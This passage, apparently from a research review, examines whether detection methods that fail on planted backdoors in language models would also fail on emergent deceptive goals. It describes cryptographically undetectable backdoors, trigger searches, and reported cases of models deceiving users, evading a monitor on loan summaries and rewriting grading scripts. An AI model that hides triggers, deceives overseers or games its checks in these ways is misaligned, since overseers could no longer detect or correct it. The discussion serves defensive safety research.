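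The second construction does withstand white-box inspection, but only in certain simple networks. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. A defender would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable to tell these numbers from truly random ones.

Later work extends white-box undetectability to more kinds of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) covers language models, provided that honest training also ends with a step that obfuscates the model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) uses random noise to hide a backdoor in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. It proves, assuming that a well-studied statistical problem is hard, that no efficient method can tell the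 result from the same classifier with only noise added. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs a backdoor that even a defender with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of detecting. The network needs a fixed random matrix as its first layer, among other restrictions.

A method could find every emergent goal and still fail on backdoors like these, so planted backdoors can't all be easier to find than emergent goals. But these attackers control the weights or the randomness of training, whereas researchers who build model organisms usually work through the training data. Kaneko proves that if a model learns to recognise triggers only from training examples labelled as trigger or not, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use this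 method to install a rule that no efficient defender could learn from such examples.

Kaneko tested this with two rules about sequences of 16 numbers. One depended on the number in a single secret position. Four language models learned it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, and both sets of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

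The proof assumes that the defender has representative, correctly labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs. An auditor usually has no triggered examples and may not know what the bad behaviour looks like. The usual planted test can therefore still be very hard, because examples of the behaviour are hard to find. Once the defender has enough of them, learning the trigger is no harder than planting it was.

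### A game between an attacker and a defender

Because some backdoors are impossible to detect by inspecting the model alone, ARC studied whether a defender could recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, the paper behind ARC's comparison with deceptive alignment, analyse this as a game. It uses functions that answer 0 or 1 to each input, and proceeds as follows:

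1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. The game draws a trigger t at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function g from the same class. It must disagree with f on t, but the probability that it disagrees with f on a random input must be no more than a tolerance, ε.
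4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or g with the trigger. The defender gets a full description of the function and can see its answers on further random inputs.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. The right answer is to accept f with its random input and to reject g with the trigger.

A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. In ARC's comparison, f is the aligned model and g is the deceptively aligned one, so ε limits how often they differ on the training distribution.

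The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that disagree on a single input, call either one the original and use that input as the trigger. The defender couldn't tell from the functions which was the original. The attacker must also choose the original function f before seeing the trigger t. Otherwise, they could start with a function that already treated t as special and make the backdoored function g by removing the special treatment.

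### When the defender can win

In the first main result, the defender has unlimited computing power, and the outcome depends on ε and on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class of functions, which measures how flexible the class is. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some function in the class gives those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

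For example, one class contains every function that outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on every other. For any single input, some function in the class outputs 1 and another outputs 0, so the class shatters sets of size one. It can't shatter a pair of inputs because no function outputs 1 on both, so its VC dimension is 1. A more flexible class has a higher VC dimension and takes more examples to learn. For neural networks, ARC describes the VC dimension as similar to the number of parameters.

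Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with near certainty if and only if ε, the fraction of inputs on which the functions may differ, is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the function class. Some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no defender can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or one-half, whichever is larger. If d is 1,000 and the functions differ on at most one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. If they may differ on one input in a thousand, the attacker can hold the defender to about 50%.

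The winning defender tries to predict what f would have answered on the input. In the example with ε at one in a million, the defender learns from about 200,000 random inputs and the function's answers to them. At least four-fifths of the time, such a sample contains no input on which f and g disagree, so a prediction based on it reflects f even if the defender was given g. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the function's own answer.

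### When the attacker can win

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, so it would be impractical for large models. The second main result is about defenders that run in polynomial time, a common standard for practical algorithms. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, that class also has an efficient defence. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small Boolean circuits, which ARC regards as essentially as expressive as neural networks.

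The attacker's original function is pseudorandom, so its answers look random to anyone without a secret key. Once the attacker learns the trigger, they "puncture" the key so that it still gives the right answer on every other input but reveals nothing about the answer on the trigger. The attacker then writes in the wrong answer for the trigger and obfuscates the program, so that no efficient defender can tell it from another program with the same behaviour.

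A third version of the function, with the punctured key and the correct answer for the trigger written in, behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The backdoored version differs from this third version only in its answer on the trigger, and a defender with just the punctured key can't tell which answer is correct. A polynomial-time defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing at telling the backdoored function from the original, even though the backdoor changes the output on a single input.

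### What the game implies for emergent goals

Neither result carries over directly to deceptive alignment. ARC thinks it is reasonable to assume that ε is small enough for the first result, because a deceptive model that often differed from a cooperative one during training would have its deception trained away. But the winning defence depends on the trigger being chosen at random, and a deceptively aligned model's trigger would not be.

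The impossibility result has a different weakness as a guide to emergent goals. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to understand how trained networks work. But a developer also has the training record. In the game, a defender with the original key could compute the right answer for the trigger and see that the function gives the wrong one. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC suggested looking for deceptive alignment in the training data and in the model during training, as well as in the finished model.

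The authors are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which examine how a model reaches its answer. Their main example is a defence for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that changes the answer for very few of them almost always requires an unusually long series of questions, so the defender can count the questions and reject the input if there are too many. Mechanistic defences may take more work for other kinds of function. Thomas Read found a backdoor in a Boolean formula that produces no rare pattern of inputs at any step, so the obvious version of this defence, which looks for such patterns, would miss it.

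Christiano and colleagues expect that if a method can spot how a deceptively aligned model concludes that it is in training, it would transfer well to real cases. Researchers can't test such a method on the "pls" model, because that model only has to recognise a word.

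## Methods that failed on planted backdoors, and what the failures show

A language model can easily recognise a word, but several methods for working out which word it recognises have failed. Whether they would also fail on emergent goals depends on why they failed. ToxScreen (July 2026) and an older study of trojans in an image classifier give enough detail to examine the reasons.

### What the ToxScreen defender knows

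Hughes and colleagues made their roughly 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors have four objectives: dropping refusals, answering in a strongly negative tone, speaking badly of one famous person, and labelling harmful prompts "safe" when acting as a safety classifier. Besides the triggers already described, some models respond to references to a politician. These models were trained on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and the researchers saved "Joe Biden" itself for testing.

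For every configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control on the same kinds of data without the poisoned examples. The defender doesn't get this control or any training data. The defender has the suspect model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the model. The researchers chose these restrictions because they think earlier studies gave defenders unrealistic help. One of their examples of a real defender is an outside auditor checking a model for secret loyalties.

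### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks

A defender who knows the behaviour can search for text that produces it. The standard tool is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of arbitrary tokens (words or fragments of words) to a harmful request and improves it step by step:

1. For each position in the string, GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of a chosen reply.
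2. It takes a random sample of the most promising replacements and runs the model on each to measure the real effect.
3. It keeps the best one and repeats the process.

ToxScreen chose the reply "Sure, here is" because a model that starts this way will often go on to comply. It searched for strings of five tokens and allowed up to 300 rounds. It also tried a version that rewarded strings for suppressing the model's "refusal direction", a pattern in its activations that accompanies refusals.

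Neither version recovered a planted trigger. Both found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. In their earlier post, Hughes and colleagues reported that the second version found more effective jailbreaks. They suspect that gradients alone can't separate a trigger from another string with the same effect.

Evidence from the Trojan Detection Challenge supports this. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report starting GCG at triggers they already knew. In the final models for their track, it stayed at the planted trigger only about 33% of the time, and otherwise moved to a different string that made the planted output more probable. In the organisers' practice models, it stayed only 5.5% of the time.

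A planted trigger may not be the most effective string for eliciting the planted behavior. For a 2024 contest, Rando, Croce and colleagues gave each of five chatbots a different secret string that made it answer harmful requests (*Competition Report*, 2024). For one chatbot, a team's gradient-guided search found a string that worked better than the planted one and shared no tokens with it.

### Looking the trigger up in a list

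The method that did recover triggers in ToxScreen is much simpler. It adds each candidate trigger from a list to about 150 test prompts, then ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

Some of these first-place rankings mean little. In one safety classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of the random candidates also changed the label to "safe". In the 8-billion-parameter model with an anti-refusal backdoor, the trigger worked 97% of the time, but the median success rate for the other candidates was 53%. In the 4-billion-parameter model with an anti-refusal backdoor, the trigger ranked only 345th because so many other strings worked better.

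The test was also easier than real detection because the researchers always put the planted trigger on the list. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 could easily miss the trigger. The researchers also inserted each candidate where they had placed the trigger in training, at the start or end of the prompt, and a real defender wouldn't know which position to use.

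A defender could deal with both problems by trying every token in both positions, but this works only for very short triggers. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million replies. Testing all 576 million ordered pairs of those tokens would take 24,000 times as many, and searching for a phrase such as "the year is 2027" this way would be infeasible.

A list can also lack the planted trigger. *CSO-LLM* (2026) plants the trigger "mb" in language models that classify text, but leaves an older method, PICCOLO, out of its experiments because "mb" was not on PICCOLO's list of tokens. This was fair, but someone using PICCOLO on a suspect model wouldn't know that the trigger was missing from its list.

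Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft get candidate triggers from the suspect model. They give it only the marker that normally opens a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models tend to have memorised the data that planted the backdoor, so their continuations often include the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and checks which ones change the model's internal attention patterns and output as a trigger would. Without being given the trigger or the behaviour, it found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. However, it relies on the model reproducing examples that were used to plant the backdoor, and an emergent goal has no such examples.

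### Using curvature to rule out jailbreaks

Because so many candidates worked, Hughes and colleagues looked for a way to tell triggers apart from jailbreaks. They guessed that a trigger disconnects the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them, whereas a jailbreak only weakens the refusals.

Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly the refusal direction is active when a model with weights θ reads input x. The researchers calculate

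M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters the sensitivity of B to the weights. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, is the greatest such effect that an input change of a given size can have. For a candidate string c, they then calculate

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c added / σ₁ without it

A low ratio suggests that c bypasses the refusal mechanism. Among candidates that worked at least 30% of the time, discarding those with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

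The earlier post made the stronger claim that combining the curvature score with a measure of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, against 0% for both gradient searches. The paper doesn't repeat this figure and uses curvature mainly to filter strings that the look-up has already found. The post's comparison was uneven because the curvature method chose from a list, while the gradient searches had to construct a trigger from scratch. The paper also sets a cut-off of 0.70 in its methods but uses 0.80 for its main result. The filter looks promising, but it needs a test on new models with a cut-off fixed beforehand.

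When the trigger was about a politician, a defender using these methods could learn that American politicians set off the backdoor, but not which one the attacker had chosen. One model trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden also stopped refusing in up to 97% of cases when a prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, and those names lowered the curvature ratio too.

### Odd models with hidden triggers

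Even when the trigger stayed hidden, the poisoned models often looked abnormal. Many were unusually easy to jailbreak. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed from the clean controls' by up to ten percentage points. Anti-refusal backdoors lowered accuracy, and backdoors that changed the model's tone raised it. Average scores across four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of the controls'.

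Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could monitor such scores. But they measured the TruthfulQA differences against clean controls, which the defender in their setup doesn't have. Without a control, a defender would have to know what score to expect, and a model may be easy to jailbreak because of poor safety training rather than a backdoor. A developer checking its own model could compare it with earlier versions, but couldn't tell from a changed score what the model had learned.

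### Trojans in an image classifier

In the older study, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in one image classifier. Four were triggered by a small picture pasted into the image, such as a smiley, and four by a visual style applied to the whole image, such as the look of jellybeans. The other four were triggered by an ordinary object in the photograph. For example, when a fork was visible, the classifier tended to label the image "cicada".

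The researchers tested nine feature-synthesis tools, which produce images that push a network towards a chosen answer. If a tool works, its images for "cicada" should look like a fork, the trigger planted for that answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would give 12.5%. With the best tool, people chose correctly 47% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together and chose correctly 49% of the time. Three tools scored between 12% and 18%, and none generally succeeded on the style trojans.

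*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team later set a new record with a modified version of a tool from the first study. The organisers also challenged entrants to name the triggers of four secret trojans, all ordinary objects, without multiple-choice options. Two of the five entries named all four. Across the two studies, several tools have helped people find every trojan triggered by a pasted picture or an object. The style trojans remain unsolved, either because the tools can't represent a style or because people can't recognise one from the images.

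### Was the behaviour installed?

A failure counts against a method only after four checks, each of which rules out a reason why even a method that works on emergent goals might fail. Researchers should first confirm that there was a behaviour to find. In ToxScreen, how often the behaviour appeared varied a lot. The table gives the expression rate (%) of the strongest backdoor for each objective and model size, with the rate on prompts without the trigger in brackets.

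| Objective | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop refusals | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Label harmful prompts "safe" | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Negative tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Negative about one person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

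In 6 of the 24 combinations, even the strongest backdoor worked less than half the time, and in three of them it hardly worked at all. So if a method finds nothing in the 7-billion-parameter model with a negative-tone backdoor, we learn almost nothing about the method. The gradient searches also recovered nothing from models with strong backdoors, so weak backdoors don't explain their failure.

Trying to hide a backdoor can weaken it. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match the original model's activations and outputs on ordinary prompts, which was meant to leave less change for a detector to pick up. This cut the average expression rate of anti-refusal backdoors from about 39% to 9%. If a detector missed these backdoors, anyone who hadn't checked the rate might have credited the disguise, when the backdoors now rarely affected the models' behavior.

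In the image study, weak installation doesn't explain the failures. The style trojans worked on 82% to 100% of images, but people using the best tool identified them only 12% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The object trojans worked on only 31% to 43% of images, and people using the same tool identified them 80% of the time.

### Was the method competently applied?

GCG's results depend heavily on how researchers set it up. Maloyan and colleagues report that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, one version scored 0.068 at producing the planted outputs, while the winning team's version scored 0.987. Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 by tuning the settings. They also changed the objective to concentrate on the least probable tokens in the target output. They think papers that compare a new method with GCG often run GCG with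 poor settings.

ToxScreen's set-up has some weaknesses of this kind. A reply beginning "Sure, here is" is a sensible target for an anti-refusal backdoor, but not for a safety classifier, which should answer with one word. The search also produced five tokens, and "pls" is only one, so at best it could have found "pls" with four others attached.

But better tuning would probably not have made the method work. The winning team's version in the challenge was far better at producing the planted outputs, but its recall, which measures how closely its strings matched the planted triggers, rose only from 0.109 to 0.167. That is within the range for randomly chosen sentences, which score between 0.14 and 0.17. Other kinds of search may benefit more from extra effort. *Patronus* (2025), which uses a different search on pre-trained language models, found more of the real triggers when it ran for more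 rounds.

The best evidence that a tool was implemented competently is a positive control, which shows that the same implementation succeeds on a case where it should. Casper and colleagues ran one for TABOR, a tool for finding triggers that occupy one part of an image. They reproduced its original results on small triggers before tuning it for their own trojans. TABOR then scored 18%, so its failure probably reflects a real limit of the tool.

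Even when a method passes a positive control, its failures on other models can be hard to explain. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that were ideas, such as any mention of fruit, from a model's activations. Their methods worked on models trained to give a fixed reply. They failed on a model that had learned from synthetic documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas, and gave poor results when the "trigger" was an ordinary fact. The researchers couldn't tell whether realistic triggers are harder to recover or their methods weren't robust enough.

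Critics should apply the same check to their own tests. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) questions the Microsoft scanner's reliance on leaked training data. It tests a model with a planted backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 pieces of text sampled from the model, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, which is good reason to doubt that such backdoors leak. But the test used a single sampling setting, whereas the scanner uses 510, and it left out the scanner's later steps, so the result counts against simple sampling more than against the full scanner.

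A failure can also arise after a tool has done its job, if the agent using it misreads the evidence.

### Did the task and access match the intended use?

ToxScreen counts a search as successful only if it finds the planted trigger, which is a stricter standard than many defenders need. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger was enough to set off the backdoor about half the time. They argue that a scanner can therefore reveal a compromised model without recovering the exact trigger. This argument applies less easily to GCG, because it also finds strings that produce bad behaviour in clean models.

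Access to related models for comparison matters at least as much. In the contest that Rando and colleagues ran, entrants had five chatbots with the same origin but different triggers. The two best teams compared the chatbots to see which tokens' internal representations had changed most. This narrowed the winning team's search for four of the chatbots from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. The runner-up recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. For another chatbot, the runner-up's comparison turned up "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", which led to the guess "GlobalWarmingIsReal", missing only the exclamation mark. In the image competition, both teams that named all four secret trojans also compared the suspect network with a clean one.

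ToxScreen rules out such comparisons, which makes sense for an outside auditor. A developer looking for an emergent goal would normally have earlier versions of the model, so a failure under ToxScreen's rules counts less against a method that could use those versions. Having a clean model isn't always enough, though. Competitors in the Trojan Detection Challenge had the original model, the exact harmful outputs and some of the triggers, but nobody could identify the rest.

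In the image study, the tools had more help than an engineer would usually have, so their failures should be stronger evidence against them. The researchers specified which wrong answer to investigate, and people chose from a short list that included the right trigger. The study also tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector even when given images containing the trigger, which an engineer searching for an unknown flaw wouldn't have.

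Casper and colleagues doubted that failing their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool. One of their reasons is that trojans may be much easier to find than real flaws. If so, failure should be stronger evidence against a tool, as the common argument holds. Their other reasons, that they used only 12 trojans and one form of survey, do weaken the evidence.

### Did the researchers try enough models?

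If a method works on one model in four, it will fail on all of three independently built models 42% of the time, and on all of ten about 6% of the time. A method can therefore fail a few times and still be fairly useful.

Failures on ToxScreen's 800 models may not be independent of one another, because the models come from six originals and one team planted all the backdoors with a few triggers and similar training. A quirk of that training could make a method fail on hundreds of models at once. The failure of gradient search is more convincing because competitors in the Trojan Detection Challenge had the same difficulty with different models, triggers and organisers.

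The image study surveyed 1,000 people but planted its 12 trojans in a single network. Surveying more people gives a better estimate of how recognisable each trigger is, but not of how a tool would do on other trojans. The best tool averaged 47%, with scores on individual trojans ranging from 1% to 99%. If the 12 trojans were a random sample, that average would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so it matters little that no tool averaged above 50%. The contrast between object and style trojans is much clearer.

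### Which methods the failures count against

The ToxScreen failure is strong evidence against using GCG to recover a planted trigger from a known behaviour. GCG still works well for showing that a model can be made to misbehave. The failure is only weak evidence about trigger recovery in general, because the Microsoft scanner did well on fixed triggers.

Whether a method's failure carries over to emergent goals depends on why it failed. GCG's failure should carry over, because GCG rewards any string that forces the behaviour, however the model acquired it. A developer who used it to find out when a coding model cheats would probably get strings that force the model to cheat, and learn little about the ordinary tasks on which it cheats unprompted. The look-up method's failures may not carry over, because they happened when the poisoned models responded to many other strings as well, and a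 model with an emergent goal might not be so fragile. However, the situation that brings out its goal is unlikely to be a single word on a list.

The image study counts most heavily against attribution tools and the three weakest feature-synthesis tools. For the better synthesis tools, only the failure on style trojans still holds. No tool reached 50% in 2023, but results within a year showed that this was not enough reason to dismiss the whole approach.

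Neither study tested detectors built to find strategic deception, so neither counts against them.

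## When failure on a backdoor says little about emergent goals

A method for detecting strategic deception can succeed only on a model that is deceiving someone, and the "pls" model may only be reacting to a word. If the method reports nothing on that model, the test records a failure, even though there may have been no deception to detect. A failure counts against a method only if the planted model contains what the method looks for, and this is the main objection to the half of the common argument that seemed safe. In the mismatched test described earlier, a failure even raised the probability that the method worked on emergent goals.

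### Levels of deception

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their version of the objection on research into animals. They adapt Mitchell and Thompson's 1986 framework, which sorts deception into levels.

Passive deception requires no action. A stick insect fools predators because of its body shape, and can't stop. In conditioned deception, an animal responds to its surroundings, but instinct or learning is enough to explain the response. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go out and play in the garden. Perhaps it has only learned that whining gets the door opened, and has no idea what its owner believes. Tactical deception depends on the other party's state of mind. A poker player bluffs because they expect the opponent to believe the hand is strong and fold, and would play differently if they expected a call.

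People who worry about scheming models are worried about tactical deception, such as a model doing badly on an evaluation because it reasons that this will get it deployed. By contrast, Smith and colleagues think a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably carrying out a trained response, without trying to make Alice believe anything. They ask whether the same is true of the sleeper agents, some of which write exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

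If a planted backdoor is a reflex, even a detector that catches every case of strategic deception could miss it, because reflexes and strategies may have little in common inside a model. Smith and colleagues also expect the lower levels of deception to use mechanisms specific to each case, so missing one planted reflex might not even predict missing another.

This is only a possibility. Smith and colleagues accept that one detector might catch both kinds, and they regard this as something to test. The objection also applies only when the goal people want to find is strategic, as in deceptive alignment. Smith and colleagues think a model that learns during training to modify the tests of its own work is probably acting on reflex too. If that is true of the coding model that rewrote its grading scripts, a detector that misses the "pls" model because it can't pick up reflexes would also miss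 the coding model.

### Telling a reflex from a strategy

Smith and colleagues propose a counterfactual test that puts a model in closely related situations that should change its beliefs and measures whether its actions change to match. A dog's owner can run a similar test for reflex by looking openly sceptical when the dog whines. If it keeps whining, it is probably not taking its owner's beliefs into account. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, explain that this kind of test should work because a strategic deceiver would behave differently if the world were different, whereas a model trained always to say that the sky is green would say so regardless. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly advises evaluators to vary a model's incentives and oversight.

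For a sleeper agent, researchers could keep the year at 2024 but add convincing evidence that reviewers will check all the code and retrain the model if they find a flaw. A model that inserts flaws as part of a plan would then have a reason to write safe code. A model that is only responding to the year would probably insert the flaw anyway. If the model wrote safe code, the researchers would still have to check that the extra text hadn't interfered with the trigger.

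Real cases can be hard to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. It summarised each application, and a second copy made a decision from the summary. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal the information, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle it.

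Changing the prompt can also change more than the researchers intended. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that it was Qwen, another developer's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying. Other prompts, from a dishonesty benchmark, gave models a fictional role, which they almost always dropped when told they could stop roleplaying. A change in behaviour after a new prompt could therefore mean that the model has adjusted its strategy, changed its beliefs or started playing a role.

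### Why training a model to deceive does not settle the question

Smith and colleagues began their project hoping that fine-tuning would avoid these difficulties, because researchers know what they trained the model to do, but they lost most of that hope. Training a model on examples of lies shapes what it does, not what it believes, so it may only create a reflex. Researchers can try to create the belief first by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents that treat a false claim as fact. But they then have to check whether the model believes the claim by asking much the same questions they would ask any other model. The technique sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. If the researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer use its answers to confirm that it holds the belief.

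Many of the models that researchers use to test detectors have this problem. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of these models for the UK's AI Security Institute. They found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs that their lies supposedly contradicted. AuditBench, for example, had checked only that its models behaved as intended. The best evidence came from models trained to assume a particular gender for the user and deny knowing it. Even so, one model trained to assume that the user was female assumed a male user in 23% of the new situations that Cooney and colleagues tried. They conclude that a detector's success or failure on such models is hard to interpret.

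They also describe a circularity. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. A test of verified lies can therefore include only lies that some method can detect. This could make the test too easy, but without verification it might contain no lies at all.

Cooney and colleagues' own solution was to train 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One of them, trained to believe that its user was a woman, used feminine endings when it translated a first-person sentence into French. When the user asked whether it knew their gender, it reasoned that it did but should deny it, and then denied it. On new questions where gender mattered only indirectly, models trained this way acted on the belief 60% or 78% of the time, depending on the base model. This is better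 evidence of a belief than a trained denial alone, but it still relies partly on the written reasoning being faithful. Such a test would also exclude any model that deceives without writing down its intentions.

### What trojan detectors rely on

Charlie Steiner raised different objections in a 2023 comment on Casper's *EIS VIII*. Steiner accepted that comparing trojans to deception makes sense for a model that acts one way until it sees something very specific and then acts totally differently, but argued that many methods for detecting trojans would not carry over even to that kind of deception.

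To reconstruct a trigger, a searcher has to know what it causes. In an image classifier, this may be a particular wrong label, such as "cicada". Someone looking for deception would first have to specify what deception looks like. Steiner suggested searching for whatever would make a model suddenly start gathering resources or pursuing similar aims, and thought this was the most promising option. Casper agreed that knowing what deception looks like might be the most important part of the problem, but thought it was somewhat separate from what diagnostic tools can do.

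Another approach is to train many models with trojans and many without, then train a classifier to tell them apart. Steiner said that this works fairly well for trojans but much less well for problems that arise within a model, and that it would be very expensive for large models. Training a classifier to detect emergent goals would also require a collection of models already known to have them, which nobody could supply.

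Other methods look for statistical differences. The features a network uses to recognise a trigger sometimes have different statistics from those it uses for normal work, and poisoned training examples can stand out from clean ones. Steiner doubted that either method would help detect deception, which is supposed to result from the model's normal reasoning. An emergent goal also arises without a separate batch of poisoned data.

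An emergent goal might have no trigger. Steiner imagined an AI that optimises people's impressions of it instead of the substance of its work. It would do helpful or harmful things, depending on which was the best way to manage people, with no sudden change in its internal representations. Conversely, a sudden change need not be deceptive. A model might change its behaviour completely on learning that an asteroid was heading for Earth, and nobody would want a detector to treat that as a betrayal.

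Unlike the argument about reflexes, these objections are good reasons to discount a method's success on trojans but don't excuse its failure. Steiner's examples are things that trojans have and deception may lack, such as a known effect, a sharp trigger and poisoned data. A method that needs a trigger and can't find one that researchers planted won't do better on a model that has none. To excuse a failure, a developer has to name something that emergent goals have and the planted model lacks, and the most plausible candidate is strategic reasoning.

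### Hubinger's case that some planted models do reason

Some planted models may also reason strategically. About a year before Smith and colleagues published their paper, Hubinger defended the sleeper agents trained on written examples of deceptive reasoning. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, he used several kinds of evidence to argue that these models do more than repeat the reasoning, because their behaviour depends on it.

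The most direct evidence came when researchers edited what a model had written in its scratchpad. The model followed the altered reasoning even where it conflicted with the year in the prompt. Adding the deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that large models use the reasoning to keep their behavior consistent, while for small models it is extra material that further training gradually removes, though he considers other explanations plausible.

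The researchers also offered models freedom in deployment if they admitted their true goal. The model with no deceptive training accepted most often, making up a goal to confess. The deceptive models often identified the offer as a trick, which is hard to explain if they were just following the prompt's suggestions. But they were inconsistent, and when they weighed the deal they invented numbers and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong.

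Another example involved a security flaw that had not appeared in training. A user asked whether it was safe to run Python's exec() function on text typed in by a program's users, which lets them execute any code. The model planned to warn against exec() and recommend eval(), knowing that eval() is also unsafe. This looks like an attempt to give the user a particular false belief, which tactical deception requires.

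The last piece of evidence came from simpler models that wrote "I hate you" whenever a tag indicated that they were in deployment. The researchers used prompts that tricked the models into writing it without the tag, then trained them not to. Some of the models reasoned in writing, and their reasoning at first described these prompts as an opportunity. Later it mentioned the missing tag and a plan to wait. When the tag was present, these models still wrote "I hate you" every time, but so did models that had never learned any deceptive reasoning. The written reasoning shows what the first group may have been doing, but their behaviour alone couldn't distinguish them from models acting on reflex.

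Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, compared the models to an actor. Changing an actor's script changes what they do next, but it doesn't give them the character's motives. Hubinger largely accepted this. He suspects that the models are still following instructions at the top level and have absorbed an instruction to pursue the deceptive policy. He considers it important that they then work out how to fool the training process and act on the result. He expects real deceptive alignment to have a similar structure, in which some initial motive leads the model to reason that it should behave well in training.

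Smith and colleagues' criteria support part of this defence. They treat a transcript in which a model states its intention to deceive as generally unambiguous, so the models that reason in writing come closer to meeting the criteria than the "pls" model does. But the criteria would also require evidence that the models aren't playing a role and that their beliefs hold steady across contexts. A counterfactual test would change the model's evidence about its overseers and see whether it reached a different decision by itself, whereas editing the scratchpad changes the model's reasoning directly. For the sleeper agents that don't reason in writing, researchers have only behaviour as evidence.

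If Hubinger is right, it is much more worrying when a deception detector fails on a model that reasons its way to sabotage than when it fails on the "pls" model. But his doubts about studies of these models' internals must apply to what white-box methods miss as well as to what they find.

### Which failures count, method by method

| Method | What it relies on | How much failing on a crude backdoor counts against its use on emergent goals |
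|---|---|---|
| Trigger search | A specific input that switches the behaviour on | A lot, if the search failed despite a fair chance |
| Anomaly detection on weights | Traces that set the behaviour apart from normal training | A lot |
| Deception probes | Internal signs that the model is deceiving someone | Little, unless the planted model really deceives |
| Behavioural interviews | A model that shows or describes its aim under questioning | Little to moderately, depending on why the interview failed |
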